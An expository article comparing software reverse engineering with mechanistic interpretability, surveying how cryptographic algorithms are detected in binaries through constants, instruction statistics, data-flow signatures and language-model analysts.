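# Finding known algorithms inside neural networks with methods from reverse engineering

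## Programs, networks and what it means to find an algorithm

Reverse engineering is the study of a finished artefact to find out how it works when its plans are missing. In software, the artefact is usually a binary, a compiled program stored as machine instructions and data without its source code. Security analysts reverse engineer binaries to understand malware and look for vulnerabilities, and they often want to know whether a piece of code implements a known algorithm. They commonly look for cryptographic primitives, the basic published building blocks of cryptography, such as the AES cipher or the MD5 hash function. A hash function turns an input of any length into a short digest. Analysts can often identify the primitive without reading most of the program.

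Neural networks pose a similar problem. Training produces a very long list of numbers, and no one writes down what procedure those numbers carry out. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to work it out. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this aim to a programmer's attempt to turn complicated binaries back into readable source code. If the comparison is good, the techniques for recognising a known algorithm in a binary might also work on a network.

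### What a binary keeps

A compiler translates the source code that people write into instructions for a processor, and discards most of what made the source readable. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) lists what is lost. Comments and the names of variables and functions mostly disappear, as does much of the information about types (whether a value is a number, a piece of text or something else). Loops and if-statements become jumps from one instruction to another, and a data structure may survive only as a pattern of memory accesses. Optimisation obscures the original structure further, since a compiler may paste the body of one function into another or write out the repetitions of a loop one after the other. Some names can remain in a symbol table, but developers who want a smaller or more opaque file remove the table by stripping the binary.

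The binary still contains everything the processor needs, though. Decompilation translates this machine code back into a readable program. The result should behave like the original source but will seldom be identical to it, because many different sources could have produced the same binary. Tools such as Hex-Rays and Ghidra do this routinely. In an example in *Decaf* (2026), Ghidra's output has none of the source's function names, type names, variable names or comments, so the analyst gets tidy code with no explanation of what it is for. Language models now help analysts work out what such code does. *Decompiling the Synergy*, a study of 48 people working on two test binaries, found that participants assessed functions containing known algorithms up to 2.4 times faster with a model's help, though the models' hallucinations also did harm.

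Static analysis means examining a binary without running it, and dynamic analysis means examining it while it runs on chosen inputs. In *An Observational Investigation of Reverse Engineers’ Processes*, Votipka, Rabin and colleagues (2019) watched 16 experienced reverse engineers retrace a recent job. They mostly began with static methods, skimming for anything recognisable, and ran the code later to test a specific hunch. One participant had a program from a cheap camera and would have needed emulation to run it, which means running machine code in a simulated processor so that one can control and record its inputs and outputs. Setting that up would have taken so long that he kept reading the code instead.

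### What a network keeps

A neural network's weights are the fixed numbers that determine what it computes. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing one input. In the simplest kind of layer, each neuron multiplies the incoming activations by its weights, adds up the results and applies a non-linear function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), defined as ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which changes negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

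Two such neurons can implement a small algorithm that computes the absolute difference between a and b. One neuron has weights 1 and −1, so it computes ReLU(a − b). The other has weights −1 and 1, so it computes ReLU(b − a). The sum of their outputs is the absolute difference. A reader could work out this algorithm from the four weights without running the network. Large networks are harder to read because they have billions of weights, and nobody chose those weights to be easy to understand.

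Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position in the text. This vector is called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and every layer adds its output to it. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and all the layers pass information through it. MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers consist of neurons like those above and work on each position separately. Attention layers move information between positions.

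An attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. Each head chooses earlier positions in the text and copies information from them, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how its weights combine into two matrices, one for each half of that job. Write xᵢ for the residual stream at position i. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the score for attending from position i back to position j is

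sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ M xⱼ,

where M is the query-key or QK matrix. A function called softmax turns the scores for position i into positive shares aᵢⱼ that add up to one. The head then adds

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ N xⱼ

to the residual stream at position i, where N is the output-value or OV matrix. So M settles where to look and N settles what to copy, and one can study either without the other. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The QK part leads back to "Sally", and the OV part writes "Sally" into the stream, which makes it a likely next word. (The name for a head that does this is an induction head.)

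Researchers also experiment on networks while they run. Ablation means overwriting an activation, usually with zero or an average value, to see what the network can no longer do. Patching means replacing an activation with one from another input to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates patching with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". Researchers run the model on the Louvre prompt and save its activations, then run it on the Colosseum prompt with one of the saved activations patched in. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that activation carried information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, patching leaves grammar and everything else unchanged, which ablation cannot do.

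*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) describes patching as still a central tool of the field, but a null result can mislead. If either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting only one leaves the answer unchanged. An experimenter who tests them one at a time may therefore conclude that neither matters.

### The analogy and its critics

Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, set programs and networks side by side:

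| Computer program | Neural network |
|---|---|
| Binary | Parameters (the weights) |
| Processor or virtual machine | Architecture |
| Memory | Activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

A feature direction is a combination of activations that stands for one property of the input. Olah's main conclusion, drawn from the last row, is that interpretability researchers have to split activations into pieces that make sense separately. Reverse engineers have the same problem with a block of memory, because they have to decide where one variable stops and the next begins before asking what either means. Without knowing what x and y are, they can't make use of a statement like y = x + 5. Single neurons are sometimes suitable pieces, but often they are not, partly because of superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons, so that features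 share neurons.

The analogy also gave Olah a reason for optimism. People come to understand large programs even though no one can check them on every possible input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. A network's weights are likewise a finite description of what the network does on every input.

*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* (December 2022) contains interpretability researcher Neel Nanda's notes on a call with Itay Yona, an expert in reverse engineering software and hardware. Yona told Nanda that reverse engineers rarely try to recover the whole source code. They make educated guesses and look for shortcuts, often a motif that rarely appears outside one kind of task. Yona's example was image decompression, which involves a lot of floating-point multiplication. If the code that handles input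 images calls a big block of these multiplications, that block is very probably the decompressor, though the call alone would be weak evidence.

Nanda took from this a possible way to study networks:

1. Choose a behaviour whose mechanism one wants to find.
2. Train a toy model on it, as simple as possible while still a good stand-in for the real network.
3. Work out how the toy model does it.
4. Distil the characteristic patterns, or fingerprints, of that mechanism.
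5. Scan the real network for them.

The notes describe a match at the fifth step as non-rigorous evidence, and Nanda admitted he was biased because he already thought about the field this way. The notes also say the two fields differ greatly, because software stores its inputs in standard formats that an analyst can look up, whereas much of the work on a network is finding out how anything is represented.

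The fifth step also assumes that the real network learned the same method as the toy network, and it can't succeed otherwise. Sawant and Krejčí call the general version of this assumption the universality hypothesis: similar networks trained on similar data form similar circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a given behaviour. A two-layer toy network and a large language model are not obviously similar, so each fingerprint needs evidence that it transfers from one to the other.

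Florian Magin, who had worked on automated reverse engineering at a research institute for three years, thought the conversation had left out the tools. Manual reverse engineering is feasible, Magin replied, only because tools developed over a few decades handle the parts people have managed to automate. Programs like IDA, Ghidra and Binary Ninja first run an automatic analysis, which can take hours on a large binary. Much of that time goes into building graphs, such as the data-flow graph, whose nodes are values and operations and whose edges show which result feeds which operation. Later passes look for patterns in the graphs and replace each with a single larger node, so that many optimised instructions become "copy this string".

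Magin suspected that network research could borrow these later passes, since a network is already a graph of computations. He thought induction heads might be a first example of a larger node, though he had not looked into them closely. He expected some difficulty because compilers typically keep a function in one place to save space, and a network most likely will not. The reply suggests that the fifth step is the most laborious. Magin thought toy models mattered because he hoped software could then recover the same patterns in big models without a person inspecting each one.

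### Same answers or same steps

Suppose a program prints 5050 when asked for the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to 100. It may add one number at a time in a loop, keeping a running total of 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on. Or it may use the formula n(n + 1)/2, multiplying 100 by 101 to get 10,100 and then halving it. Both methods give the same answer for every n, so we cannot tell which one the program uses from its inputs and outputs alone. The methods differ in their intermediate values, the quantities that an algorithm computes on the way from input to output.

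The claim that a system implements an algorithm can therefore be about its outputs only, or about its intermediate values too. The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made the same distinction for theories of the mind. *Re: Pylyshyn: Against Imagery*, a University of Southampton course discussion, uses "weak equivalence" for matching inputs and outputs and "strong equivalence" for a match at the level of the program, whatever the hardware.

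We can test the stronger claim by changing a value while the program runs. If we stop the loop after it has added 50, when the running total is 1275, and change the total to 1375 before letting it continue, it will print 5150. The formula has no running total to change. The corresponding test for a network is patching, in which we replace the activation that supposedly holds the running total with its value from a different input and check whether the output changes by the amount the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical treatment of such tests, uses "interchange intervention" as a synonym for a patch.

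Even the stronger claim depends on someone deciding how closely the intermediate values must agree. A loop that adds numbers counting down from 100 has running totals of 100, 199 and 297, and most programmers would still call it the same algorithm as the loop that counts up. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also cites earlier work that found a many-to-many relationship between circuits and explanations.

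In cryptography, a program's correct outputs are usually good evidence of the steps it follows. *Towards Automated Augmentation and Instrumentation of Legacy Cryptographic Executables* (2020) relies on the fact that an input and its digest together usually identify one hash function, and there is no known way to compute MD5's digests without following MD5's steps. Addition, by contrast, can be done by many different algorithms, and the same is probably true of most things that networks learn.

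### Looking for a suspect

People have studied how to recognise cryptography in compiled code for about two decades, according to *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (2026), and the earliest tools matched constants. Many algorithms contain fixed numbers that rarely occur elsewhere. Such a number can serve as a signature, which is a pattern chosen in advance whose presence is evidence of a particular algorithm. *Where's Crypto?* (2020) lists these data signatures alongside methods that analyse data flow and methods that compare a suspect routine with a reference implementation. The three approaches use constants, structure and behaviour, respectively, as evidence.

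One analyst in the study by Votipka and colleagues mentioned all of them. He said that for MD5, one can simply google the constant. He thought one piece of malware used Blowfish, a published cipher, so he downloaded an open-source version and compared its structure with the malware's code. He then ran both on a file of zeros to check whether the malware used standard Blowfish or a modified version.

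Each kind of evidence has a rough counterpart in networks. The counterpart of a constant is a weight signature, a property that can be computed from the weights without running the network. Elhage and colleagues used one to find heads that copy. A copying head raises the score of whatever token it attends to, so the matrix that describes its effect on the output should have mostly positive eigenvalues. (An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose line it leaves unchanged.) A random matrix should have about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads showed significant copying by this measure, and inspecting their weights supported the result. The signature is strong evidence but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the scores of some of the tokens it is supposed to copy.

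A network's structure is defined by which components feed into which others. The counterpart of comparing programs' outputs is looking for a behavioural fingerprint, which is a pattern of outputs or internal activity on chosen inputs that is characteristic of one algorithm.

All of this assumes a candidate algorithm, but much interpretability research begins without one. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an approach that "identifies the roles of network components" from one that "identifies network components for given roles". Circuit discovery takes the first approach, starting from a behaviour, looking for the parts that produce it and only then asking what algorithm they implement. Searching for a named algorithm is closer to the second, although Sharkey and colleagues have single concepts in mind more than whole procedures.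 Such a search tests a definite prediction that can fail, but it misses any algorithm nobody thought to look for. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock, using Fourier transforms. A person might have used simple carries instead, and a search for those would have found nothing.

A scan's precision is the share of its reported matches that are real, and its recall is the share of real instances that it reports. Both numbers can be hard to interpret without the base rate, which is how common real instances are. Suppose a binary has 10,000 functions, ten of which implement AES, and a scanner finds nine of the ten but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. Its recall is 90 per cent, but because it also flags about 100 functions that don't implement AES, its precision is 9 in 109, or roughly 8 per cent. If 1,000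 of the functions implemented AES, the same error rates would give a precision of about 91 per cent.

An analyst examining a binary often has some idea of which algorithms it is likely to contain. In an example from Votipka and colleagues, a secure messaging app very probably contains cryptography. Analysts seldom have a comparable reason to expect one published algorithm over another in a network trained on ordinary text.

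## Scanning binaries for cryptographic constants

The simplest way to find a known cipher in a binary is to search the file for numbers that the cipher's specification fixes. AES, for example, encrypts data in rounds, and each round replaces every byte with another byte from a 256-entry table called an S-box (substitution box). The table begins 63, 7c, 77, 7b in hexadecimal (base 16). A program with a different table could not decrypt messages from standard AES programs, so every compatible program has to store the table or compute it.

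### Where the constants come from

Without the S-box, every step of AES would be linear, and an attacker could recover the key by solving simultaneous equations. Other constants make each round slightly different from the last, because some attacks exploit identical rounds. Hash functions also need constants as starting values. Many different numbers would work equally well for these purposes. If a designer picked the numbers freely, outsiders might suspect the designer of hiding a weakness, so designers usually take them from a public formula.

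To build the AES table, one treats each byte as an element of a finite field with 256 elements and takes its multiplicative inverse (zero stays zero). One then mixes the bits with a fixed linear map and combines the result with the byte 63 by XOR, an operation that flips a bit wherever the second number has a 1. MD5 adds a different constant at each of its 64 steps. The constant for step i is

Tᵢ = ⌊2³² × |sin i|⌋,

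with i in radians and the brackets meaning "round down". Since sin 1 is about 0.84147, T₁ is 3,614,090,360, or d76aa478 in hexadecimal. SHA-256, a newer hash function, starts from eight values, which are the first 32 binary digits after the point in the square roots of the first eight primes. The square root of 2 gives 6a09e667. Sines and square roots have nothing to do with hashing. They supply digits that look random, which is why the constants make good signatures.

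### From bytes to code

Hex-Rays' post *FindCrypt* introduced a plug-in of the same name for the disassembler IDA. The plug-in searches a program for the constants of about three dozen algorithms, renames each table it recognises, and adds the table's address to a list. Signsrch, a standalone program, does a similar search and also covers compression and multimedia formats.

Such tools produce terse output. In an example from *bfcrypt* (2011), a small firmware scanner, the tool reports the number 243f6a88 at offset 8bc90 (its distance from the start of the file) and d1310ba6 at offset 8bcd8. These are the first entries of two tables in the Blowfish cipher, both taken from the digits of pi. The offsets are 72 bytes apart, which is the length of the first table and further evidence that the match is real.

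An offset shows where the constants are but not which code uses them, so the analyst next uses the disassembler to find the instructions that refer to that address, and reads the code there. *Crypto Identification* (2012), a post about another IDA plug-in, distinguishes between constants in a data area that code points to and constants written directly into an instruction. In both cases the analyst can go directly to the relevant code.

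YARA is a general pattern-matching tool for which analysts write their own rules. A rule can list byte strings and set how many of them a file must contain. One public rule for the hash function MD5 lists ten four-byte strings and requires any five. Eight of the ten are MD5's four starting values in both byte orders, because processors differ in which end of a number they store first. SHA-1, another hash function, begins with the same four values, so a rule that required only four matches would also flag SHA-1. *MD5_Constants*, the rule's entry in the malware database MalwareBazaar, lists 23,641 sightings between August 2023 and July 2025. *SHA1_Constants*, the entry for the corresponding SHA-1 rule, lists 29,712, the latest from July 2026. These figures count matches, and nobody has checked how many are correct.

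### How often a match is an accident

Suppose a scanner looks for one 32-bit constant at every byte of a random 10 MB file. There are about 10⁷ positions, and each matches with probability 1/2³², so the expected number of chance matches is

10⁷ / 2³² ≈ 0.002.

A database of 1,000 such constants would produce about two chance matches per file. A single 16-bit constant would produce about 150. Requiring several constants makes chance matches much rarer. A rule that requires any five of ten 32-bit constants would match about two in 100 billion random files of this size.

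But short or ordinary-looking constants match more often than the formula predicts, because real files aren't random. They contain long runs of zeros, many small numbers and tables unrelated to cryptography. Programmers also reuse constants. Signsrch recognises TEA, a small cipher, by the number 9e3779b9, which comes from the golden ratio. The ciphers Serpent, RC5 and RC6 use the same number, as do some ordinary hash tables.

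Fan, Biswas and Garman, in *R+R* (2024), tried to reproduce the results of 12 detection tools and found that some misidentified algorithms. DRACA gave a program containing XTEA, a variant of TEA, a score of 50 per cent for "RC5 or RC6" and only 34 per cent for TEA. DRACA's method is unpublished, but RC5 and RC6 share the constant 9e3779b9 with TEA and use one other, so a match on one of the two would give 50 per cent. Signsrch mistakenly detected AES in every tested build of a program that handled an ordinary mathematical matrix.

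### When the constants are missing

Some algorithms have no constants worth searching for. RC4 starts with the numbers 0 to 255 in order and shuffles them using the key, and RSA works mostly with large numbers that differ for every key. Gröbert (2010), in *Automatic Identification of Cryptographic Primitives in Software*, compared six scanners on programs built from common libraries. All six found MD5, one found RC4, and none found RSA. Other algorithms have constants, but the program computes them when it starts. Hex-Rays left the cipher IDEA out of FindCrypt for this reason.

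Detection also depends on the compiler. Five of the tools in the study by Fan and colleagues could detect MD5, and all five found it in every program built with Microsoft's compiler but in no program built with Clang. One likely reason is that programs often carry MD5's constants inside instructions, which a compiler can rearrange, whereas an S-box is usually stored unchanged in a data area. The difference between compilers is consistent with Gröbert's more favourable result, because most of the 2010 test programs were built with Microsoft's compiler.

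Malware writers can hide constants deliberately or avoid standard algorithms. Gröbert describes malware that used a custom cipher with 58 rounds and a version of SHA-1 with modified starting values. Fan and colleagues ran three scanners on the ransomware CryptoLocker. Two found cryptography in the September 2013 version, but none found any in the versions from November 2013 and January 2014. Hex-Rays argued that most programmers leave S-boxes alone because they can't predict how a change would affect the cipher's security. Storing an S-box in disguised form and restoring it at run time avoids that risk because the cipher stays the same.

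### Counting instructions

A looser signature needs no constants. Encryption and hashing consist largely of arithmetic and bitwise operations such as XOR, so a tool can flag functions in which these operations make up a high share of the instructions. Juan Caballero and colleagues proposed this in 2009 for instructions recorded while a program ran. *Crypto Identification* applies it without running the program, and measures the share in each basic block (a run of instructions with no jumps into or out of the middle). Its method can ignore instructions that XOR a value with itself, because compilers use them just to set the value to zero.

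The post's example is a sample of the Citadel malware with 9,526 basic blocks. Only 23 of them had a share above 30 per cent, at least ten instructions and no more than one call to another function. An analyst could read those in a few minutes. They included Citadel's modified stream cipher, which no list of published constants would cover. However, the method only finds code that resembles cryptography, and the analyst still has to identify the algorithm.

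The workshop paper *Mnemocrypt* (Pacteau, Vitale and colleagues, 2025) aims to detect custom ciphers with fewer false alarms. The team trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 43 features of functions from two cryptographic libraries. The features include the proportions of different instructions, the number of loops and how often particular operations appear. The team ran the classifier on 231 malware samples containing 277,193 functions. Nobody knew in advance which functions were cryptographic, so the team checked the flagged ones by hand, or a random sample of them when there were too many.

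| Method | Functions flagged | Functions checked | False alarms | Implied real finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mnemocrypt | 158 | 158 | 18 (11.4%) | 140 |
| FindCrypt | 530 | 158 | 55 (34.8%) | about 345 |
| Instruction shares | 663 | 158 | 61 (38.6%) | about 407 |

The last column applies each method's error rate to everything it flagged. Mnemocrypt had by far the best precision, but it probably found fewer than half as many cryptographic functions as FindCrypt did. On test programs where Pacteau and colleagues knew which functions were cryptographic, it missed 275 of 564, even at a confidence threshold of 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent in the malware test. All of its false alarms on the malware were compression routines or other complicated data processing, which use much the same instructions as ciphers.

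### A table in many forms

Older scanners do not include ML-KEM, a method for agreeing on a secret key that is designed to withstand quantum computers, because the United States only standardised it in 2024. The most careful recent work on constants, *Static Detection of Post-Quantum Cryptographic Algorithms in Stripped Binaries* (August 2026), presents a scanner called Kestrel that derives its signatures from the ML-KEM standard's public parameters.

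ML-KEM multiplies polynomials using the number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that works with whole numbers modulo a prime. The transform needs a table of 128 constants,

zᵢ = 17^r(i) mod 3329,

where r(i) is i with its seven binary digits reversed. The table begins 1, 1729, 2580, 3289. Many programs instead store each entry multiplied by 2¹⁶ modulo 3329, which makes later multiplications faster. The first entry then becomes 2285, or −1044 in programs that allow negative numbers. Optimised versions may also reorder the table. A search for one fixed string of bytes would miss most of these forms.

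Kestrel converts the numbers it reads to a common form and reports a match if at least 32 of the 128 constants appear close together, in any order. A signature for neural networks must also tolerate changes in order, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes.

A random number below 3329 has a 3.8 per cent chance of being one of the 128 constants. On that basis, a scan of 6,224 files on a Linux system should have produced about four false matches at Kestrel's threshold, but it produced none. The highest score for a file without ML-KEM was 27, and every file with it scored 128. This gap is reassuring, although only about half of the files were distinct because one of the two directories scanned was a link to the other. The reported recall of "128 of 128" refers to constants found in one table, not to programs. The programs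 with known answers came from five codebases.

The scan found ML-KEM in 12 programs, including the remote-login program OpenSSH and the container software Docker. A query to OpenSSH confirmed that it offers ML-KEM. Docker's table came from the standard library of the Go programming language, and the table alone can't show whether Docker ever uses it. In another test, Kestrel found a complete table on a disk even though someone had deleted the program and recovery tools could not restore it.

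The same study tested several ways of hiding the table. Shuffling it made no difference. Spacing out the entries lowered the score only to 86, and splitting them between two places lowered it only to 64. Storing the table in XORed form or computing it at start-up cut the score to 8, and Kestrel missed both programs. The program that computed its table still exchanged keys correctly.

### Language models as analysts

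When a scan finds no constants, someone has to read the code. *CREBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models do this without human help. Its 432 challenges combine 48 ciphers with three ways of storing the key and three levels of difficulty. The easiest level has no compiler optimisation, the second has heavy optimisation, and the third also hides the constants with XOR. The scanner Signsrch identified 20 of the 48 ciphers at each of the first two levels but only one at the third.

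The models worked as agents and were given the binary, Ghidra's decompiled code and a set of analysis tools. They had to name the cipher, extract the key, rewrite the program's encryption in Python and find the secret input that the program accepts. Each task was worth 25 points. GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models, averaged 64 points over all the challenges. Three human experts attempted 48 challenges from the hardest level and scored 92.19. On the same 48, GPT-5.4 scored 47.60, even though it kept the best of three attempts and the experts had one. It reached 62.69 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These scores date from spring 2026, and newer models would probably do better.

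RC4, which most of Gröbert's scanners missed, was the easiest cipher for the models, with an average score of 91.74. Their typical mistake was to identify an obscure cipher as a famous one. GPT-5.4-mini wrongly answered AES 306 times, often for ciphers such as ARIA and Square that have a similar overall design. When Chen and colleagues had experts compare the models' work with their own, they noticed that people tended to keep considering several candidates, while the models settled on one and kept trying to verify it.

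GPT-5.4 solved a challenge that used XOR to hide the constants of the Serpent cipher. It recognised Serpent from its 32 rounds of bitwise operations and its key expansion, in which each new word combines the words one, three, five and eight places back. Hiding the constants had not changed how the code combined values.

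## Matching the flow of data: Where's Crypto?

Two compilers can turn the same line of source code into different machine code. They pick different registers (the small storage slots inside a processor), put independent instructions in a different order and build constants in different ways. But these choices don't change which operations use which results. A data-flow graph records only those connections, so an analyst can describe an algorithm as a small graph and search for it inside the larger graph of a program, a problem known as subgraph isomorphism.

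In 2015, Pierre Lestringant, Frédéric Guihéry and Pierre-Alain Fouque published a method for finding cryptographic algorithms in programs. They build a graph from a program's instructions, rewrite it into a normal form (a standard shape that equivalent pieces of code should share) and search it for the graphs of known algorithms.

### One step of MD5 as a graph

MD5 keeps four 32-bit numbers, a, b, c and d, and updates one of them at each step. Write f for a bitwise mixture of b, c and d, and m for a piece of the message. The first step computes

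b + ((a + f + m + d76aa478) <<< 7),

where d76aa478 is the constant T₁ and "<<< 7" means rotating the 32 bits seven places to the left, so that bits pushed off the left end come back on the right. As a graph, the step looks like this:

```
  a    f    m    d76aa478
   \    \  /    /
        add
         |
   rotate left 7     b
          \         /
              add
```

Here are two programs that carry it out:

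| Program A | Program B |
|---|---|
| r4 ← a + f | r5 ← d76a0000 + a478 |
| r4 ← r4 + m | r5 ← m + r5 |
| r4 ← r4 + d76aa478 | r6 ← f + a |
| r4 ← r4 rotated left by 7 | r6 ← r6 + r5 |
| r4 ← r4 + b | r6 ← r6 rotated left by 7 |
| | r6 ← b + r6 |

To build a program's graph, one adds a node for each operation and draws an edge to it from whatever last wrote to the registers it reads. The register names then drop out. Before the rotation, program A has computed

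((a + f) + m) + d76aa478

and program B has computed

(f + a) + (m + (d76a0000 + a478)).

Rewriting makes these equal. A rule called constant folding replaces any operation on constants with its result, so d76a0000 + a478 becomes d76aa478. Another rule merges nested additions into a single node with many inputs, because neither the grouping nor the order of the inputs affects the sum. Both programs now have one node that adds a, f, m and d76aa478, and their last two instructions complete the graph above. A scanner looking for d76aa478 as four consecutive bytes would have missed program B.

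The addition of b stays separate because rotating a sum does not generally give the same result as rotating its parts and then adding them. Rewriting has to respect such differences, and it can because integer operations on a processor are exact and obey known laws. When a 32-bit sum is too large, the processor discards the extra bit, and the laws still hold for every input. Floating-point operations break some of these laws because the processor rounds after each one. In double precision, (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 gives 1, but 10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) gives 0. Neural networks compute with floating-point numbers, and the networks have no comparable normal form.

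### Too little rewriting and too much

Some equivalent pieces of code still have different graphs. A program can rotate x left by 7 with one instruction, or it can combine x << 7 with x >> 25, where << and >> shift the bits without wrapping them around. *Identification d'Algorithmes Cryptographiques dans du Code Natif* (Lestringant, 2018) treats these as two normal forms and handles them with composite signatures. The search first looks for either form and marks each match with a new node. The signature of the whole algorithm then refers only to the new node.

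Simplification can also remove the pattern. With MD5's published starting values, a + f equals ffffffff, which acts as −1 in 32-bit arithmetic. If the graph includes the code that sets the starting values, constant folding will combine a, f and T₁ into the single number d76aa477, removing both the four-input node and the constant T₁. Lestringant attributes the method's trouble with MD5 to the inclusion of the starting values.

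Differences between implementations also caused problems with AES in three of five cryptographic libraries. Botan, for example, read part of the key one byte at a time, and OpenSSL calculated a value that the signature represented as a table lookup. The method was fast when it worked. For AES-256 in the library TomCrypt, rewriting reduced the graph from 3,209 nodes to 1,693, and the whole analysis took about two-thirds of a second. MD5 took 57 milliseconds. Lestringant also reports few false positives, which is plausible for patterns this detailed.

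The method worked on a recording of the instructions a program executed, so the analyst had to be able to run the program and know roughly where its cryptography was. It also treated the recording as a straight list of instructions, on the grounds that ciphers contain few branches, and so left out the loops and checks that usually surround a cipher.

### Following the paths through a function

In *Where's Crypto?*, Carlo Meijer, Veelasha Moonsamy and Jos Wetzels set out to remove these drawbacks and to find unpublished ciphers. Makers of car keys, access cards and satellite phones have often relied on secret ciphers, and a security tester with only the firmware has to find the cipher before testing it. The team's tool, a plug-in for the disassembler IDA, uses symbolic execution to analyze the code without running the program. It works through the code with symbols in place of actual inputs,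 so a register may hold "x + 3" instead of a number.

Branches are difficult for symbolic execution because it can't always determine which way the program will go. For example, a loop that runs to the end of a message of unknown length could stop or repeat after each round. Following both possibilities every time would soon become unmanageable, since 20 such branches in a row give more than a million paths. The tool therefore follows both only when it first reaches a branch. When it reaches the same branch again on the same path, it takes the same direction as before until it has gone round n times, then takes the other direction. For a typical loop, this gives one graph with no rounds and another with n. The tool also records what must be true for the program to take each path, so it can resolve some later branches without splitting again.

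*Where's Crypto?* sets n to 4. Constant folding can merge the first round with the starting values and the last round with the program's final steps, but the two middle rounds should remain intact.

The tool simplifies the graph while building it. Before adding a node, it applies the rewriting rules and reuses an equivalent node if one already exists. For example, x + x, 2x and x << 1 all double a number, so they become the same node. Programs also often store a value in memory and load it later. Because equivalent addresses share a node, the tool can recognise when a program reads from an address it has just written to, and replace the read with the value written. At the end, the tool deletes every operation that doesn't affect the function's return value, memory outside the function's temporary workspace, or a call to another function.

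### Signatures for families of ciphers

Analysts write signatures for the tool in a small dedicated language. It has the usual operations, such as XOR and shifts, and a wildcard called OPAQUE that matches any single operation. With the wildcard, an analyst can describe a whole family of ciphers, including ones they have never seen. "Where's Crypto?" argues that nearly all secret ciphers belong to a few known families.

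One such family is the Feistel ciphers, which include DES, the predecessor of AES. A Feistel cipher splits each block of data into halves L and R. In each round, the old R becomes the new L, and the new R is

L ⊕ F(R, K),

where ⊕ is XOR, K is a key for that round and F is a function that differs from one cipher to another. The signature therefore fixes the XORs and the way the halves change places, and leaves F open. Since a wildcard covers only one operation, the team wrote eight versions of the signature, in which F is a chain of one to eight operations.

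Another signature describes shift registers, which many cheap devices use to generate a stream of random-looking bits. In each round, the register moves its bits along by one place and fills the gap with a new bit computed from the others. The most typical version of the signature has this pattern nested inside itself four times:

OR(AND(1, OPAQUE), OPAQUE << 1).

The AND picks out a single new bit, and the OR puts it into the gap.

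Hash functions such as MD5 process a message in blocks and use the result for one block in the computation for the next. This family has no fixed operation for a pattern to start from, so "Where's Crypto?" uses a separate search for it. The search looks for three memory reads at evenly spaced addresses at least 16 bytes apart. It finds the shortest path in the graph from the first read to the second, then checks whether a path with the same kinds of operations leads from the second to the third. In effect, it detects that the program processes each block in the same way, regardless of which operations it uses.

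### Tests on real programs

"Where's Crypto?" first tested its method on three algorithms that Lestringant and colleagues had identified in 2015: XTEA, MD5 and AES. Compiling them with three compilers at every available optimisation level produced 30 builds. Signatures specific to each algorithm matched in all 30. Matching took one or two milliseconds for XTEA and up to about a third of a second for MD5, not counting the time to build the graphs.

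Searching a whole file takes much longer. The team tried the tool on four programs and libraries from OpenWRT, an operating system for routers. The largest, OpenSSL's 1.7 MB cryptographic library, took almost 40 minutes on a mid-range desktop computer. The tool found most of the algorithms. It missed RC2, which has a structure like a Feistel cipher, because RC2 uses ordinary addition where the signature requires XOR. It missed Twofish because the cipher's round function is too long for the eight-operation limit. It also missed SHA-512, whose graph of more than a million nodes took longer to build than the team's ten-second limit allowed, but found it when given 30 seconds.

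Some false positives came from similarities between cipher families. The tool reported a Feistel cipher in AES's key expansion, which can in fact be written as a Feistel structure. It also mistook CAST, ARIA and SM4 for AES. All three use lookup tables heavily, as AES does, and the signature describes how the code uses the tables but not what they contain. An S-box scan might have helped here, since it checks the constants in the tables.

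The more ambitious tests used 11 once-secret ciphers, most of which had been leaked or reverse engineered. They included one that protected GSM phone calls and another from remote car keys. No signature was designed specifically for any of these ciphers, but the tool placed ten in the right family. It missed Red Pike, a British government cipher that, like RC2, uses addition where the signature has XOR.

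However, the team compiled these 11 from public source code. Its final test used four real firmware images, three from industrial equipment and one from a Volkswagen. The tool found DES, AES and MD5, which are all published, but missed the only secret cipher, Megamos, which is used in car immobilisers. Megamos contains a shift register, but the Volkswagen firmware computed the new bit in a subroutine and then used an if-statement to decide how to update the register. "Set b to a" and "if a is true, set b to true, otherwise set it to false" do the same thing, but only the first gives an edge from a to b. *Where's Crypto?* excludes such cases because cryptographic code ought to avoid them, since the time a branch takes can reveal secret data. The Volkswagen firmware suggests that designers of secret ciphers don't always avoid them.

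### Obfuscated code

A compiler uses only the equivalences its authors built into it, so a researcher can study its output and add rules to match. *Where's Crypto?* relies on this, and assumes that someone has already removed any obfuscation. A program that disguises code is free to use other equivalences. For whole numbers, x + y always equals

(x ⊕ y) + 2(x AND y).

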